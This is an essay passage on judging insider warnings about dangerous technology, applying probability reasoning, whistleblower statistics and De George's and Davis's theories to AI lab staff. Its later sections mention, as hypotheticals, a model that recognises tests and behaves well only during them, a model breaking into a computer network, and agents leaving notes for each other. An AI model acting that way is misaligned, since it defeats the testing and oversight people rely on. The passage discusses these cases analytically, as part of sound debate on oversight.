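Warnings from staff at one lab can lack independence even if nobody copied anybody. Many of the staff trained in the same university departments, read the same papers and look at the same test results. If a test is faulty, everyone who relied on it will make the same mistake. Warnings from two people who reached the same worry from different evidence are stronger evidence than warnings from fifty who read one memo. In the Therac case, Frank Borger in Chicago had separate evidence of the fault. He went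 looking for the software error because he had heard about the accidents in Tyler, but the fuses on his own machine had been blowing before then.

A count of signatures also means little without the number of people who declined to sign. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, and each has an 80 per cent chance of signing a warning if the system is dangerous and a 20 per cent chance if it is safe. About 200 employees would then sign even if the system were safe, and their letter would sound alarming to an outsider who didn't know that the other 800 had declined.

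People who believe in rapid progress tend to join labs, and worried people tend to join safety teams, which raises the number of warnings whether or not the current model is dangerous. Departures can make worry seem rarer or more common than it was, depending on whom an outsider asks. If 20 of a lab's 100 employees are worried and 10 of them resign in protest, a survey of the remaining staff will find that 11 per cent are worried, while a journalist who interviews the people who resigned will find that all of them are.

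An insider's history of objections can help outsiders judge a new warning. An engineer who has objected to every launch for ten years adds little by objecting to the next one. Roger Boisjoly had accepted earlier shuttle flights in normal conditions, even with some damage to the O-rings, so his objection to a launch in the cold was more informative.

### Why famous warnings mislead

People remember warnings that came before disasters and forget most of the others. Suppose that all 16 systems correctly flagged as dangerous in the example end in disaster, and that historians write about all of them but only about 2 per cent of the 196 false alarms. Readers will learn of 16 correct warnings and about 4 false ones, and will conclude that insiders are right 80 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 7.5 per cent.

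Challenger could easily have been one of the forgotten cases. If the statisticians' estimate of a 13 per cent risk was about right, the shuttle was likely to reach orbit that morning. Had it done so, the engineers' objection would have been just as sound, but few people outside Thiokol would have heard of it, and managers might have cited the flight as proof that the seals worked in the cold.

Bouville (2007), in *Whistle-blowing and morality*, connects how people judge whistleblowers to moral luck, the way praise and blame depend on results nobody controls. Two employees may have equally good evidence when they speak, but the one who stops a catastrophe becomes a hero, while the one who loses a job over a product that turns out to be safe gets pity.

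Knowing the outcome also changes how strong the earlier evidence seems. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an obscure nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups how it had ended, giving each a different ending, and asked everyone how likely each ending had been. People who had heard an ending tended to rate it as more likely than people who had heard none, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Because of this hindsight bias, someone who reads Boisjoly's July memo today, knowing what happened six months later, will probably find it more conclusive than an equally careful reader would have in 1985.

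### How often investigators confirm reports

One way to avoid this selection is to count every report an organisation receives and how many it confirms. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes such figures. According to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024, the NRC substantiated an average of about 22 per cent of concerns about reactors over five years, and 47 per cent of concerns about other users of radioactive material, such as fuel plants and hospitals. For reactors, the rate was 26 per cent in 2023 and 18 per cent in 2024.

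Many of these concerns are not about technical faults. Discrimination was the most common category, and licence holders, acting officially, raised 48 per cent of the wrongdoing concerns in 2024. The figures therefore don't measure how often an engineer who reports that a pump is dangerous is right.

A report can be true even if an investigation fails to substantiate it. According to the Better Government Association's *'Nobody Really Cares'*, nuclear workers filed 687 complaints between 2010 and 2016 alleging that employers had retaliated against them for raising safety concerns. The NRC investigated about a third and upheld none. It is hard to believe that none of the 687 complaints was valid. Some complaints end before anyone reaches a conclusion. Of the 2024 discrimination cases that had passed the NRC's initial screening and since closed, 83 per cent ended because the worker withdrew.

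Substantiation rates are higher for reports to company hotlines. NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Executive Summary and Regional Data Highlights* (2026) puts the rate at 83 per cent for reports of an imminent threat to people, animals or property, the highest of its 24 categories. Only nine categories were above 50 per cent. NAVEX supplies reporting systems to employers, and its database held 2.37 million reports from 4,052 organisations in 2025, according to *Whistleblowing* (2026), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net. The previous year's edition gave overall rates of 42 to 47 per cent for public companies, depending on the region. Reports of imminent threats may be substantiated more often because they often describe something an investigator can go and look at, such as a blocked fire exit.

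None of these percentages can go into the formula as a likelihood ratio, because a substantiation rate is closer to the formula's result, the chance that a problem exists once someone has reported it. If that chance is 22 per cent and the risk was 2 per cent before the report, the report's likelihood ratio was about 14. If the risk was already 10 per cent, the ratio was only about 2.5. The published rates are not enough to determine which ratio is closer to the truth.

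They are also hard to apply to AI. A nuclear inspector can check a complaint against a rule and a piece of equipment. Some complaints about AI labs can be checked in a similar way, such as a claim that a company skipped a test it had promised to run. There is no similar way to check a prediction that a future model will escape human control, and it would be a serious mistake to take 22 per cent as the chance that such a prediction is right.

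### Motives and personal costs

Insiders can have selfish reasons to keep quiet or to speak. A motive weakens a warning if it would lead the person to give the same warning about a safe system. If someone has a grudge strong enough to denounce any product the company made, their warning has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gives an outsider no evidence of danger, even if the product is dangerous.

Once outsiders can check the evidence, an insider's motives matter much less. Bouville thinks that for someone whose life was saved by a greedy or vengeful whistleblower, thanks would be more appropriate than objecting to the motive. Likewise, if a leaked test result is genuine and complete, the leaker's desire for revenge doesn't make it less accurate.

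When outsiders cannot check a warning, they often look at what the speaker gave up to give it. Bouville cites interviews with whistleblowers by Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe, in which two thirds had lost their jobs or had to retire and 84 per cent suffered severe depression or anxiety. These figures may exaggerate how much people usually lose by speaking up, since an employee whose manager listens and fixes the problem may never be counted as a whistleblower. One scholar Bouville quotes even defines whistleblowers by the retaliation they receive.

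In *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, Kumar and Santoro judge whistleblowers' intent by asking whether they expect to lose more than they gain by speaking. They developed this "harm test" for leaks of government secrets, but it works in much the same way for an engineer who gives up shares to speak out. They also require whistleblowers to have adequate evidence and not to disclose anything they know to be false.

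Both requirements are needed, as the earlier example of insiders who warn about 20 per cent of safe systems shows. Suppose three quarters of those false alarms come from people who do not believe their own warnings. If warning requires a large personal sacrifice that deters all of these people and nobody else, the false-alarm rate falls to 5 per cent, and a warning raises the estimated risk from 2 to 25 per cent instead of 7.5. But if three quarters of the false alarms are honest mistakes, the same sacrifice cuts the rate only to 15 per cent, and a warning raises the estimated risk to about 10 per cent.

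Jacob Coxon's forfeiture of his equity therefore rebuts the suspicion that he was promoting Anthropic's shares, but it is little evidence that he was right. Such a sacrifice might be evidence of accuracy if people sure enough to give up a fortune are right more often than their hesitant colleagues. That would have to be shown for the kind of judgement in question, and nobody has shown it for forecasts of catastrophe.

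### De George's conditions for going public

Philosophers have mostly approached whistleblowing from the insider's side, asking when an employee may or must speak. The philosopher Richard De George gave the best-known answer in 1981, and it includes a demand for evidence that is useful to listeners too. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces the passage. De George thought that engineers may go public about a product's safety if they meet three conditions:

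1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. They have told their superiors.
3. Having got no satisfaction from their immediate superiors, they have tried every channel inside the company, including the board of directors.

They have a duty to go public only if they also meet two more:

4. They have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company's policy is wrong.
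5. They have strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

When an insider meets the evidence condition, an impartial observer can largely judge the warning by the documents rather than by the insider's reputation. The observer therefore no longer needs to estimate how often such people raise false alarms.

Harris, Pritchard and colleagues (2019), in *Engineering Ethics*, think the conditions are sometimes too strict. An employee's superiors may be causing the problem, and a disaster may come before the employee has tried every channel, as when Boisjoly had one evening before the Challenger launch. Companies can also withhold the documents an employee would need to prove the case. Even when a protest is unlikely to prevent the harm, it may give the people at risk a chance to decide for themselves, which the Challenger astronauts lacked because they did not know about the O-ring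 problem.

The philosopher Michael Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, makes the more basic objection that the standard theory does not fit what people know about real whistleblowers. Kline (2006), in *On complicity theory*, lists three supposed paradoxes, which Davis called burden, missing harm and failure. The theory treats whistleblowing as a duty to prevent harm when the personal sacrifice is reasonable, but whistleblowers often suffer terribly. It also requires that there be a harm to prevent, but some whistleblowers reveal wrongdoing that threatens nobody's safety, or speak after the damage is done, as Boisjoly did when he testified to the commission. Finally, it assumes that whistleblowers will succeed, but they often fail.

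Davis based the duty on complicity instead. In the version that Harris and colleagues quote, people who voluntarily belong to a legitimate organisation must reveal what they know from their work if they believe, correctly and with good reason, that the organisation is doing something seriously wrong and that their work will contribute to the wrong unless they speak. They don't have to show that speaking will prevent harm, or try internal channels first.

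Kline thinks Davis misread both the standard theory and some of the famous cases. He also objects that complicity cannot explain why governments and the public protect whistleblowers, even when a disclosure may lead to job losses and cost the company money. The obvious explanation is that the public wants to know about dangers and gains little from an employee's clear conscience. This objection is persuasive from a listener's point of view, but Davis's account still plausibly explains why someone might feel obliged to speak with little hope of changing anything.

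The two theories differ on whether an AI researcher who fears the race towards superintelligence must go public. If rival labs will carry on regardless, the researcher can hardly have strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm, so De George would permit a warning but not require one. Davis could require one, provided the lab is doing something seriously wrong and the researcher's work contributes to it.

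### Whether anyone can prove the danger of an opaque system

An insider can sometimes meet De George's evidence condition even for a system that its own makers cannot explain, because an impartial observer does not always need an explanation. Fritz Hager could make the Therac-25 deliver an overdose before anyone had found the error in its program, and his measurements would have convinced any reasonable person that hospitals should stop using the machine. Similarly, a lab employee with complete records of a model breaking into a computer network can show that the model is able to do it without knowing which parameters were responsible.

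People who want to warn about a model can support their case more easily than people who want to show it is safe. One well-documented failure can refute a company's claim that something is impossible, but a model can pass any number of tests and still be unsafe.

An investigator may be unable to reproduce a failure that an employee saw at work, because a model that recognises tests may behave well during them. AECL's engineers struggled to reproduce the Tyler overdose even on the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that could not recognise a test. For AI, the original records therefore matter more than a later demonstration, and an employee who has only a memory of the incident will struggle to convince anyone impartial.

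Early anomalies are harder to use as proof. An impartial observer who saw records of agents leaving notes for each other would want to know how often such behaviour leads to trouble, and a lab may not have kept count.

The wording of De George's condition helps a little here, because the employee must show that the company's policy is wrong, which does not always mean showing that the system will fail. If a two-day investigation could rule out a 5 per cent chance of a disaster, an impartial observer could agree that refusing to investigate was wrong while still expecting the system to work safely. The night before the Challenger launch, with the burden of proof reversed, the managers never gave weight to this kind of argument from the engineers.

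Evidence about a company's conduct is even easier to judge. Suppose a lab announces that its model passed every safety test, and an employee has a report showing that it failed one. Someone with no technical training could see that the announcement was false. The report would satisfy much of what Davis asks for, because misleading the public can be a serious wrong even if the model never hurts anyone, but it would not establish how dangerous the model is.

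Forecasts of extinction or permanent loss of control do not currently meet De George's evidence condition, which requires documented evidence that would convince every reasonable, impartial observer. AI specialists and superforecasters still disagreed after months of argument, which would be hard to explain if such evidence existed. An employee may still be justified in publishing such a forecast, because the condition applies only to the duty to speak. Listeners should ask what the employee has seen that other forecasters have not, and whether anyone else can examine it.
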